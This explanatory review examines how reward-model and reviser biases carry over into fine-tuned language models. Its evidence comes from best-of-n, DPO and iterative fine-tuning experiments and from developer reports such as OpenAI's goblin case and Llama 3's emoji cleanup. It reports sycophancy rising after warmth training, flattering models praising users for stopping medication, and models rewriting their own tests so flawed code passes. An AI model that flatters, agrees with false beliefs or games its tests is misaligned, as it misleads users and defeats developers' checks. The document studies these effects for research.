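The row for the highest-scored answers is the closest to a real filter, although the scorer was a language-model judge and each prompt had only one answer. The change in length was small and inconsistent, from 16 characters fewer to 159 more. There was probably little length bias to carry over, since the judge doesn't seem to have favored length on Alpaca. It gave most of the 1,000 longest answers 3.5 out of 5, well below the best scores. On a second dataset, Evol-Instruct, the same method raised Llama-2-7B's average length from 850 to 1,156 characters. In all of these comparisons, the selected sets are also much smaller than the full datasets, and the table has no random sample of 1,000 to show how much that matters.

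The fourth row adds a reviser, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which explained what was wrong with each of the long answers and then rewrote it. The prompt suggested that it might adjust the level of detail or add bullet points. Training on the rewritten answers, without any filtering, made Llama-2-7B's replies slightly shorter and Llama-2-13B's about 50% longer. It also improved them, raising Llama-2-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 3.2% to 6%. The paper gives no count of bullet points, so we can't tell whether the suggestion to add them affected the trained models' replies.

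How much of a bias carries over also depends on when training stops. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tracked one Llama-2-7B model as it trained on the rewritten answers. After an early phase, its replies grew steadily shorter while its win rate kept rising. They conclude that the model was learning better structure and not just length. It may also have been learning when to stop, since these models often hit the length limit. A developer who measured length after the first pass through the data would have overestimated how much of the added length would last.

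Shen reports that models trained on long answers tend to write long answers, but the study measured quality rather than length. In 33 of 50 sampled cases where GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest answers, the main reason was that its answer was more detailed. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful, so some of the length that carries over in such experiments is useful.

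### Warmer wording and agreement with false beliefs

Fine-tuning on rewritten answers can also change behavior that the rewriting was meant to leave alone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The pipeline had no filter, so any changes in the models came from the reviser and the training.

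The trained models became warmer, mostly during the first two passes through the data. The measure of warmth compares how likely a text is to follow words such as "My friend said" and words such as "The stranger said". On questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the trained models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Ibrahim and colleagues put the increase in agreement with false beliefs at about 40%. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate was 11.9 points even without a stated false belief.

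The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) gives an example. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm version of Mistral-Small apologized for an earlier mix-up, thanked the user for pointing it out and named John Swinney. The user had not pointed out any mix-up, and the correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

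The simplest objection is that the rewriting put errors or false agreement into the training data. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve every fact but also to validate the user's feelings. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals. If 3% of all the rewritten replies had been faulty, a sample of 50 would have contained no faulty ones about a fifth of the time.

A second set of training data makes this less likely. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. According to the preprint, the cold replies were rewritten from the warm ones, using a second prompt that removed the warmth but kept the information. Any factual mistakes from the first rewrite should therefore have reached the cold data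 too, yet the cold models showed no comparable harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to false reassurance, because the second prompt told the rewriter to remove reassurance and validation.

Other explanations fit less well. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b on one test, so training hadn't simply damaged them. Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, but a 7-point gap remained after adjusting for length.

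Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement tend to occur together in pretraining text, or that human raters have rewarded warmth over accuracy. On either account, training on one feature strengthens another that is linked to it inside the model. Counting features in the kept revisions wouldn't reveal this effect. If a reward model favored warm revisions and all of them were accurate, the selection shift for false statements would be zero, yet the fine-tuned model might still agree with more false beliefs. No one has shown this with a reward model as the source of the warmth, and a filter would usually shift warmth much less than a prompt that asks for the style of the user's closest friend.

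### Which step each experiment measured

The experiments fall into different places on the path from the candidate pool to the trained model:

| Experiment | Training method | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best-of-n | None | Selection shift for lists and bold, partly present without the added bias |
| *Bias Fitting*, best of 8 | None | Differences in selected length between reward models |
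| Zhang and colleagues, offline DPO | DPO | Rise over the starting model; possible strict amplification for bold |
| *Bias Fitting*, relabeled pairs | DPO | Carry-over of differences between reward models |
| *Long Is More for Alignment* | Supervised fine-tuning | Carry-over from selection by length, without a reward model |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Carry-over of the reviser's style, and its spread to another behavior |

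Few published experiments, if any, apply supervised fine-tuning to answers selected by a biased reward model and report how often a style feature appears in the candidate answers, the selected answers and the trained model's output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, warn that a length bias in their reward models would "propagate" into the data they select for DPO, and they correct for it in advance. The best-of-n results support this as a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how much of the bias would have reached the trained model.

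Researchers who fine-tune on best-of-n answers have mostly studied questions other than how far the reward model's biases carry over. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) describes this fine-tuning as perhaps the most straightforward way to imitate best-of-n and uses it as a baseline for its own method. In a test on movie reviews, it compares the methods on average reward, how often the reward is higher than the starting model's, and distance from the starting model. A model could do well on the first two measures either by writing better reviews or by writing more of whatever the reward model overrates.

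The missing experiment would need more test prompts than researchers often use. Suppose a filter raises the share of lists from 57% to 64%, as in the best-of-n test, and the developer trains one model on the kept set and another on a random sample of the pool. If each model answers AlpacaEval's 805 prompts once, chance alone could move the difference between their shares of lists by about 5 points, which is too much to tell whether all of the 7-point shift carried over or only half.

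## Repeated rounds: when a bias grows and when it stays level

Many developers run the process more than once. The fine-tuned model writes the next set of candidates, so the new pool already reflects what it learned from the first kept set, even before filtering. In the invented list example, three rounds of filtering and perfect copying raised the share of answers with lists from 40% to 65%. Real models copy imperfectly, and some loops have no scorer, so only experiments can show which loops make a feature grow.

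### Images selected by a classifier's confidence

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and the researchers selected 2,500 of them by simulating choices based on a score, then retrained the generator on those. The scores came from a separate classifier that correctly classifies 92% of test photographs.

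In one run, the reward was five times the probability that the classifier gave to "airplane". An image that the classifier was certain showed an airplane therefore had about 148 times the weight of one it was certain showed something else, and within ten rounds the generator had collapsed to airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in the class it considered most likely. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so this reward favored those classes even though it didn't name any, and the class shares kept drifting apart as the average reward rose.

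A reward model for text could cause a similar drift if it scored plain how-to answers above equally good answers to contested questions. But the image generator had no prompts, so images of every class competed with one another. Answers to different prompts compete in this way when a developer applies one pass mark to all of them. Keeping the best revision for each prompt would prevent the drift toward how-to answers, but it would not prevent a change in style.

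### Fine-tuning on the best answers, round after round

*RAFT* (2023) is the language-model experiment closest to a filtered loop. A 7-billion-parameter model generated 8 to 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the researchers fine-tuned the first model on the picks. They repeated the process with the updated model, usually for 10 to 18 rounds, until the reward stopped rising.

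In an early version of the experiment, the reward model mistakenly favored answers that contained emojis or the # sign, and the language model soon began to put both in random places. The researchers noticed the problem because the kept answers quickly became less diverse, and they solved it by cleaning or deleting the affected answers before fine-tuning. They don't report how often the symbols appeared, but the case directly shows a filter's bias passing through supervised fine-tuning into a model's output.

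Answer length hardly changed in the later runs. The starting model's answers averaged 145 (the paper doesn't state the unit), and the fine-tuned models' averages were between 141 and 161. The researchers had capped answers at 128 new tokens, which left little room for growth. The reward model may also have given little weight to length, and repeated selection won't increase a feature that the scorer doesn't reward. When the researchers trained against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, the average fell to between 125 and 128.

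The same paper shows that quality can fall while a reward model's score rises. The researchers trained two weak reward models, with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used a third, with 3 billion, as a stand-in for true quality. They ran the loop against each weak model and tracked its score alongside the stand-in's. At first both scores rose. Later the stand-in's score fell, while the weak model's score kept rising or hovered around a fixed level. The fall was large with the 124-million-parameter model and much smaller with the 1.3-billion-parameter one, which agreed better with the stand-in. PPO produced the same pattern. The fall typically came when the weak model's score had stalled or slowed, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

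The stand-in is also a reward model, and it picks the answer people preferred only about three-quarters of the time. If it overrated the same feature as the weak models, its score would keep rising as the language model overused that feature. The test can therefore reveal errors specific to a weak model but not biases that all three reward models share, which could easily include a preference for length or confident wording.

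### New answers in every round of preference training

Zhang and colleagues compared one large round of DPO with three small ones, using the reward model they had biased toward both lists and bold text. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers, and training covered about 60,000 prompts. In the online version, they split the prompts into three sets of 20,000. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the ranked answers. Both versions made the same number of requests to the reward model.

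Lists and bold text were about as common after one online round on 20,000 pairs as after offline training on 60,000. The later online rounds made both more common. The extra examples therefore increased their use much more when they came from successive models than when they came from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods exploit a reward model's biases more efficiently because they keep exploring and adapting to new data.

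In the online version, the researchers also updated the reference model in every round, which probably contributed. DPO penalizes a model for moving away from the reference, so with these updates the penalty no longer kept the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, three rounds with an updated reference move a model as far as one round with a third of the penalty. The comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of new answers. PPO also produced more lists and bold text than offline DPO, but part of that gap may come from PPO's lower initial penalty coefficient, which was 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

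Answers can grow longer even when the scorer improves along with the model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B judge its own answers. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of 5, averaged over three attempts. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest, and the updated model wrote and judged the next round's answers. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its answers became longer.

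Length is not a criterion in the scoring instructions. An answer earns some points for covering the question, but it earns the last point only if it is "without extraneous information". The judge may have favored length anyway, or the longer answers may have been more complete. Another model, Claude 2, may also have contributed to the extra length, because Yuan and colleagues used its preferences to decide when to stop each round of training. The win rates can't show whether the extra length was useful, because GPT-4 chose the winners and often prefers longer answers.

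### Copying without a scorer

If copying alone made habits grow, the reward model would not be needed to explain any of these results. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether it does. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They fine-tuned each model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness, and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky". The resulting model answered a set of open-ended prompts, and its unfiltered answers became the training data for the next model. Each new model started from the original model, so only the data carried the trait forward.

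GPT-4o-mini used each model's answers to 12 test questions to rate how strongly the model showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the rating was at least 15 points above the first trained model's. Because each model learns from the previous model's unselected answers, a real rise means some model showed the trait more strongly than its training data did. That is close to amplification in the strict sense, although the test questions differed from the training prompts.

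Amplification was rare and sensitive to small changes in the setup. The "lucky" trait grew with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 starting examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth round. Another trait, a mystical and effusive tone called "bliss", stayed at roughly the same strength with 250 or 1,000 answers per round. In a longer test, it lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. In a variant where models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

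Roe and colleagues then tried to reproduce cases where a trait had grown under supervised fine-tuning. When they kept the same first model and changed only the later random choices, the growth returned in 43 of 170 attempts. When they also retrained the first model, it returned in one of 170. Chance may explain many of the original cases. Thirty answers are a small sample, so a trait can easily be more common in one round's data than in the model's usual output, and the next model then starts from that higher level.

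Many of the runs in which the bias grew also broke down in ways a developer would notice. "Lucky" answers turned into strings of emojis, and hopeless ones into repeated apologies. Flattery was more worrying, because some models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards.

A simple calculation shows why a trait usually fades or holds steady. Suppose each new model starts from the original and picks up 90% of the difference between the original's behavior and the behavior in its own training data. An added trait then loses a tenth of its strength in every round, and about half is left after six. More training examples should make each copy more accurate, so the trait should last longer, which matches the results for "bliss".

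Other evidence suggests that biases can grow over repeated rounds. Roe and colleagues cite an experiment published in 2025 by Ze Wang and others, in which GPT-2, an early and much smaller language model, became more politically biased as it trained on its own articles. They also cite a 2024 theoretical result by Yi Ren and others, which shows that repeated learning amplifies biases already in a model's prior, meaning its expectations before it sees the new data. The traits in the newer experiments were mostly foreign to the original model, so a habit it already has, such as writing lists, might fade less or even grow.

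### Does selection explain the growth?

Roe and colleagues did produce reliable growth when they switched to DPO, always treating the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. This rule consistently favored whatever the latest model did more often than the original, even though no reward model scored the answers. When each round continued from the previous model, use of "lucky" and "bliss" rose, in some runs to an extreme level. A cynical view of human nature rose moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice barely changed.

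When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly didn't grow under the same rule. The exception was a run with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per round, where the trait stopped growing after the second round. The trait also didn't grow in a test where one model kept training on its own documents without a preference. These results suggest that a trait grows when training repeatedly favors it and the model keeps the gains from earlier rounds.

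This supports the view that selection makes a bias grow, but it doesn't prove it for filtered revisions. None of the experiments used a reward model to choose answers for supervised fine-tuning. Moving to DPO also changed the training method, and even one round of DPO can make a feature much more common than it is in the preferred answers. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical supervised loops, one keeping the highest-scoring answers and the other a random sample of the same size.

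Roe and colleagues suggest restarting from the original model as a defense. This defense would probably be weaker in a filtered loop, because the kept answers already contain the increases in bias from earlier rounds. If the model copies its training data perfectly, the starting point makes no difference. In the list example, a restarted model would still reach 65% in the third round, since each kept set contains more lists than the last. Restarting helps only to the extent that the new model fails to learn everything in its data.

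### Self-revision and agreement with wrong answers

Revision can also push a model in one direction even if the developer keeps every revision. Africa and Mani (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026) studied methods that train a model on its own processed outputs. They first trained models to misbehave in a controlled way. To make models sycophantic, they used about 20 examples in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. They then measured how often each model confirmed wrong values before and after one further round of training.

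| How they produced the training answers | Average change in sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model's default answer, with no selection | −0.7 points |
| Best of several answers, chosen by a separate ranking model | −1.7 points |
| Best of three, chosen by the model's own confidence | +4.2 points |
| Answers kept only if they agreed across formats | +4.2 points |
| One answer with the model's own score in front | +6.0 points |
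| A draft that the model had reviewed and improved | +7.8 points |

Africa and Mani attribute the increases to scoring, selection and refinement. But the two largest increases come from methods that discard nothing. The self-refinement method trains on every revision, so in a revision pipeline its 7.8-point increase would come from the reviser. If the reviser adds some agreement each time it rewrites the model's drafts, repeated rounds could increase agreement without any filter. The copying experiments by Roe and colleagues could not have detected this because they had no revision step.

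The difference between self-refinement and the unselected baseline is also uncertain. In comparisons that matched models and random seeds, only the method that required agreement across formats had a significantly larger effect than the baseline. The effect depended strongly on the model. Averaged over the five processing methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which had no prior training as an assistant, and fell by 0.2 points in the version with that training. A developer who revises answers with a finished chat model may therefore see little change.

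Another test used an actual reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to select answers for fine-tuning. Sycophancy again increased, while cheating on tasks and broadly harmful advice decreased. The increase in sycophancy is plausible because a Skywork reward model of the same size followed about half of users' wrong suggestions in school math in Fein and colleagues' tests. The experiment covered only one round, so it shows that training on selected answers can increase agreement with wrong claims, but not how much further it would increase with more rounds.

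The filter may not have caused all of these decreases. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16. Cheating fell by 15 to 22 points even with one candidate, when there was nothing to select, so training on the model's own outputs had changed its behavior without selection. Adding candidates didn't steadily strengthen the effect. To find out how much of a change the filter caused in a loop, a developer would need a matching run on randomly chosen revisions in every round.

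### What mixing in other data does

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their image experiment with training data that was one-third selected images and two-thirds real photographs in each round. The class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while before leveling off. They reduced 50,000 images to 2,500, which suggests that 20 images competed for each place. With that number, their proof of limited drift applies only when selected images make up less than 5% of the mixture, so the loop was stable at a share well above the range the proof covers.

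The list example shows how much the proportions matter. Suppose a fraction w of each training set has passed the filter, and the rest comes from the original pool, in which 40% of answers contain a list. Filtering still multiplies the odds of a list by 1.4. With perfect copying, the share of lists s settles where

s = (1 − w) × 0.4 + w × 1.4s / (1 + 0.4s)

| Part of the training set that passed the filter | Share of lists in the long run |
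|---|---|
| One third | 44% |
| Half | 48% |
| Three quarters | 63% |
| Nine tenths | 81% |
| All | 100% |

Mixing in even 10% original answers keeps the share of lists from reaching 100%, but keeping it near 40% requires a much larger portion. Mixing never removes the filter's effect entirely, because part of every training set has passed through the filter.

The same formula applies to a model that restarts from the original in each round and learns only part of what is in its data. If it learns three-quarters of the difference between the original and the kept set, its share of lists settles at 63%. For a model that continues from the previous round, a small gain in every round eventually brings the share close to 100%.

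The added data must come from a fixed source. If half of each training set is unselected answers from the current model, those answers already contain the lists that earlier rounds introduced, so growth slows but doesn't stop, and lists reach 53% after three rounds instead of 65%. A developer could limit the problem by saving the first pool of revisions and drawing the added data from it, since adding random revisions from the latest pool would only delay the problem.

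Human-written answers can serve as the fixed source, but they have their own biases. If the human examples are mostly long essays, mixing them in will reduce the number of lists but also make the model write more essays. The prompts also matter, because adding human-written stories may do little to stop lists from spreading in replies to factual questions.

A penalty in the scoring step can also keep the model close to its starting point over repeated rounds. *RAFT* tested this by lowering an answer's score when the current model was more likely than the original to produce it. The strongest penalty kept the model closer to the original but lowered the final average reward from 2.14 to 2.03. Such a penalty discourages useful changes as well as unwanted ones, because it depends only on how far an answer departs from what the original model would usually produce.

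For DPO loops, Roe and colleagues propose alternating preference training with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset. They suspect that the usual penalty, which works token by token, may not stop a slow drift in broader behavior, but they leave the test to future work.

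## Developers' reports on deployed models

Developers rarely publish how a reward affected a deployed model. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces an odd habit of ChatGPT's to one part of its training. The reward acted through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI also reused the model's outputs as supervised data, which makes the case similar to filtered revisions.

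### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to check those words too. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and OpenAI wasn't very worried at the time.

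The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asking the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

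That alone doesn't show that training was responsible. The prompt includes an instruction to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. These factors don't explain the change between models as easily. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that goblin mentions rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by 3,881% for the Nerdy personality, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default, and fell for Efficient and Professional. Unless Nerdy's users or its prompt changed a great deal between the two models, the models themselves must have changed.

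A rise of 3,881% means about 40 times as many mentions. One round of best-of-n multiplies a feature's frequency by at most n, so a single round would have needed at least 40 candidates per prompt to produce this rise, even if the trained model copied the selected outputs perfectly. Reinforcement learning can raise the frequency by more because it updates the model many times, and each update changes the outputs that the reward scores next.

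### How OpenAI found the reward signal

OpenAI suspected that training its models to follow personality instructions had led them to use words like "goblin" and "gremlin". It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained either word with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher, in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

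Comparing outputs to the same task keeps differences between prompts from distorting the result, but the outputs can still differ in many ways. An output with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness, so some of the higher scores may have been intended. To separate the effect of the goblins from that of general playfulness, the investigators could have run a matched-pair test, replacing each goblin with a plainer metaphor and scoring the output again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, though it concludes that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

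The 76.2% figure is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but there must have been at least 21 to produce that percentage, with 16 favoring the creature words. With 21 datasets, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 1.3% of the time. The risk of a fluke is somewhat higher if the investigators looked at many reward signals and reported the one that stood out. But the usage figures had already pointed to the Nerdy personality, so a coincidence is unlikely.

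### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward did not directly explain why the model mentioned goblins without the prompt. The investigators therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

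The same relative rise in goblin mentions can mean very different absolute numbers. For example, a fourfold rise could take mentions from 1 in 100 responses to 4 in 100 with the prompt, but from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 without it.

The figures for released models show less transfer than the training figures do. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions became 40 times as common with the Nerdy personality but only 1.6 times as common with the default one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the training figures, which follow a single model through training, because they compare two finished products. Other training may have suppressed the habit in those products' ordinary conversations. Still, much of the increase seems to have been limited to the playful personalities.

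### The part played by supervised data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop like those researchers have studied in experiments. The reward favors a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain creature words, so the model uses those words more often. Some of the outputs with those words then become supervised fine-tuning data, which makes the model even more likely to use them.

A search of the supervised data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality after its launch, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses.

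This is the best evidence in the account that supervised data passed the habit on, but GPT-5.5 may instead have learned it from the same reward during reinforcement learning, because its training started before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI published neither the share of supervised examples with creature words nor an experiment that isolates their effect. Such an experiment could compare two copies of a model, one fine-tuned on the original data and the other on the same data with each creature output replaced by a creature-free output to the same prompt.

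OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 without retraining the model. For GPT-5.5, which was already in training, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer calls this instruction a "band aid". Because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, fewer mentions of goblins in later models wouldn't show which change had mattered more.

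Another difference from filtered revisions is that the bias entered before any answers were selected, because the reward had already changed the model that wrote them. OpenAI doesn't describe how it chose which answers to reuse, but even a random choice would have put mentions of goblins into the supervised data.

Experiments show that supervised data can spread such a habit without any reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built on the goblin case by having a language model answer a wide range of questions, always including the word "Goblin", and then fine-tuning other models on the answers. When the training examples carried the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a small Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. For a Llama model, the figures were 60% and 51%.

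The habit spread much less when the training examples carried a playful persona's prompt. With those examples, the rate under that prompt was about 62 percentage points higher than the average under the others. If the same holds for OpenAI's models, reused outputs that kept the Nerdy prompt would mainly have taught GPT-5.5 how to be nerdy, while outputs with a general prompt or none would have taught it that goblins belong in any answer. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompt.

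When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt and then again under a persona, the average gap for three personas shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Much of that drop is unsurprising, since the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins without a persona. But the same first stage also reduced the gap for an unrelated habit, confirming users' wrong solutions, from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through several stages of training, so a habit learned under one persona may spread further in them than in a single-stage experiment. We can't estimate the size of the effect at OpenAI from these experiments, because every training example contained a goblin.

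A result from Anthropic suggests that supervised data may pass on some reward-model biases less strongly than preference pairs do. Its researchers deliberately trained a test model to cater to biases from a list of 51, holding out five to see whether the behavior would generalize. It generalized less well after fine-tuning on high-scoring answers alone than after training on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. That fits the earlier calculation in which preference training makes a feature much more common than it is among the better answers.

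### Emojis and apologies in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a pipeline closer to filtered revisions. For each prompt, the latest chat model usually wrote 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model picked the best one for supervised fine-tuning. Preference training followed, and Meta ran the whole cycle six times.

In the early rounds, the developers noticed "excessive use of emojis or exclamation points" in their data and wrote rules to remove or modify the affected examples. They also found the tone too apologetic, so they identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and balanced the share of examples that contained them. Some answers should include an apology, so removing them all would have been a mistake.

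The paper says only that the data needed careful cleaning because models had written most of it. It doesn't blame the reward model for the emojis, though some reward models of that year strongly favored certain formatting. The chat model may have put emojis in nearly all the candidates, and some of the data came from other sources that the reward model hadn't selected. We can't compute how much selection changed the emoji rate without knowing the rate in the rejected answers. In later rounds, Meta also used system prompts to steer the tone, style and formatting of the candidates, which changed the pool the filter selected from.

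Meta used its reward model a second time, to remove weak examples from the finished collection. It kept an example if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks. The two scorers often disagreed, and combining them gave the best recall on an internal test, meaning that the fewest good examples were lost. However, an answer that only one scorer overrates still gets in. Requiring high ratings from both would have blocked more of these answers, but also more good ones.

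For programming questions, Meta tried a stricter filter. Earlier Llama models scored each answer on correctness and style, and only answers with full marks on both stayed in the data. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. The developers then revised the answers to some of the hardest ones until the judge accepted them. This kept hard prompts in the training data, but it risks letting revisions pass because they match the judge's biases, for example by adding comments when the judge overrates heavily commented code.

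A separate set of programming examples shows that even filtering with automatic tests can let mistakes through. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, and revised the work when a test failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and later corrected. But the model could also change the tests to suit its code, so a revision could pass without fixing the mistake.

### Reused outputs in 2025 and 2026

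In newer reports, developers reuse far more model-written data, and they often filter it for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose first fine-tuning data came partly from an earlier model's solutions, kept only if they were correct and readable. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that at a later stage DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) reports about a million reused examples for a model built for robots and other physical tasks. Each example had to meet three requirements, one of which was a correct answer.

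A correctness check doesn't directly favor answers that mention goblins or use lists, but it doesn't remove them either, so any habit in the model's correct answers passes into the training data. The reviser can also set the style. DeepSeek gave a language model some modified examples and had it rewrite more data in a similar style. The finished model uses "I" more often while solving problems than its predecessor, which tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the vivid style of the model's reasoning mainly to choices by DeepSeek's engineers.

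Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives more detail about tasks with no single correct answer. Microsoft used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for multi-step tasks such as software engineering, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their outputs. Microsoft required the first two specialists' outputs to be correct and otherwise filtered them only lightly. For the third, language-model judges and simple rules also scored style, structure and "known defects". Examples of general helpfulness and safety made up a third of the examples in the final mixture but only 2% of its text, because the other examples contained much longer reasoning.

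Microsoft AI's report says that during reinforcement learning, judges working from written criteria tended to push answers toward greater length and more stylistic flourishes. The company countered this partly with a reward model trained only on human preferences, and partly with a penalty for answers whose length fell outside the usual range for their context.

The same reward model was a poor measure of safety. In an audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke Microsoft's safety policy scored at least 3 out of 5, so a filter with a pass mark of 3 would have kept them. In reinforcement learning, Microsoft therefore gave the lowest possible reward to any response that its safety judge rejected, however good the other scores were.

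These reports leave out most of what is needed to measure a filter's effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the choice of prompts and reward models for this kind of selection is poorly documented. Microsoft doesn't list the defects it knows about or give their rates before and after filtering. Such a list would also cover only problems that someone had already noticed. When GPT-5.1 came out, "goblin" was on OpenAI's list of words to check only because one researcher had happened to see the word a few times.

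## Audits of the reward model, the kept data and the trained model

A developer who filters revisions can look for biases in the reward model before it filters anything, in the revisions it kept and discarded, and in the model after fine-tuning. An audit of one can't replace audits of the others. A reward model may strongly favor emojis, but this bias won't add emojis to the training data if the reviser never writes them. A fine-tuned model may have habits that came from the reviser rather than the reward model.

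### Before filtering: comparing two rewrites

The basic audit of a reward model is the matched-pair test, but the effect of a rewriter's incidental repairs can be mistaken for that of the feature being tested. In 2024, David Reber and four co-authors introduced RATE, which addresses this by rewriting each answer twice. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes RATE as a causal method with a "double-rewrite correction".

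An invented example shows the steps:

| Version | Confident wording | Clumsy sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite, with the instruction to hedge | No | No | 0.9 |
| Second rewrite, with the instruction to restore confidence | Yes | No | 1.3 |

Hedging lowered the answer's score by 0.4, but the first rewrite also repaired a sentence, which raised the score by 0.3. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore put the effect of confident wording at only 0.1. Both rewrites contain the repaired sentence, so the 0.4 difference between their scores reflects only the confident wording. For this reason, RATE compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. If an answer starts out hedged, the rewriter adds confidence first and then removes it. The average difference over many answers estimates how much a feature such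 as confident wording adds to the score.

The error cancels only if both rewrites share it. Suppose each rewrite adds polish that raises the score by 0.1. The second rewrite then has more polish than the first, so the estimate from confident originals rises from 0.4 to 0.5. With hedged originals, the second rewrite is the hedged one, so the estimate falls to 0.3. Averaging over equal numbers of confident and hedged originals gives 0.4 again. Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared two rewrites, but they always added the feature in the first, so any extra polish in the second would have favored the version without the feature.

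A second rewrite doesn't help if the requested change alters the substance of the answer. In one example from He and colleagues, the question is why cattle can fly, and the feature being tested is replying directly before giving context. A muddled answer says that cattle have wings but can't naturally fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also gave the answer a clear, correct reply that it had lacked. When the rewriter moved the direct reply to the end of a better answer, the score fell by only 1.3, which is probably closer to the effect of directness alone.

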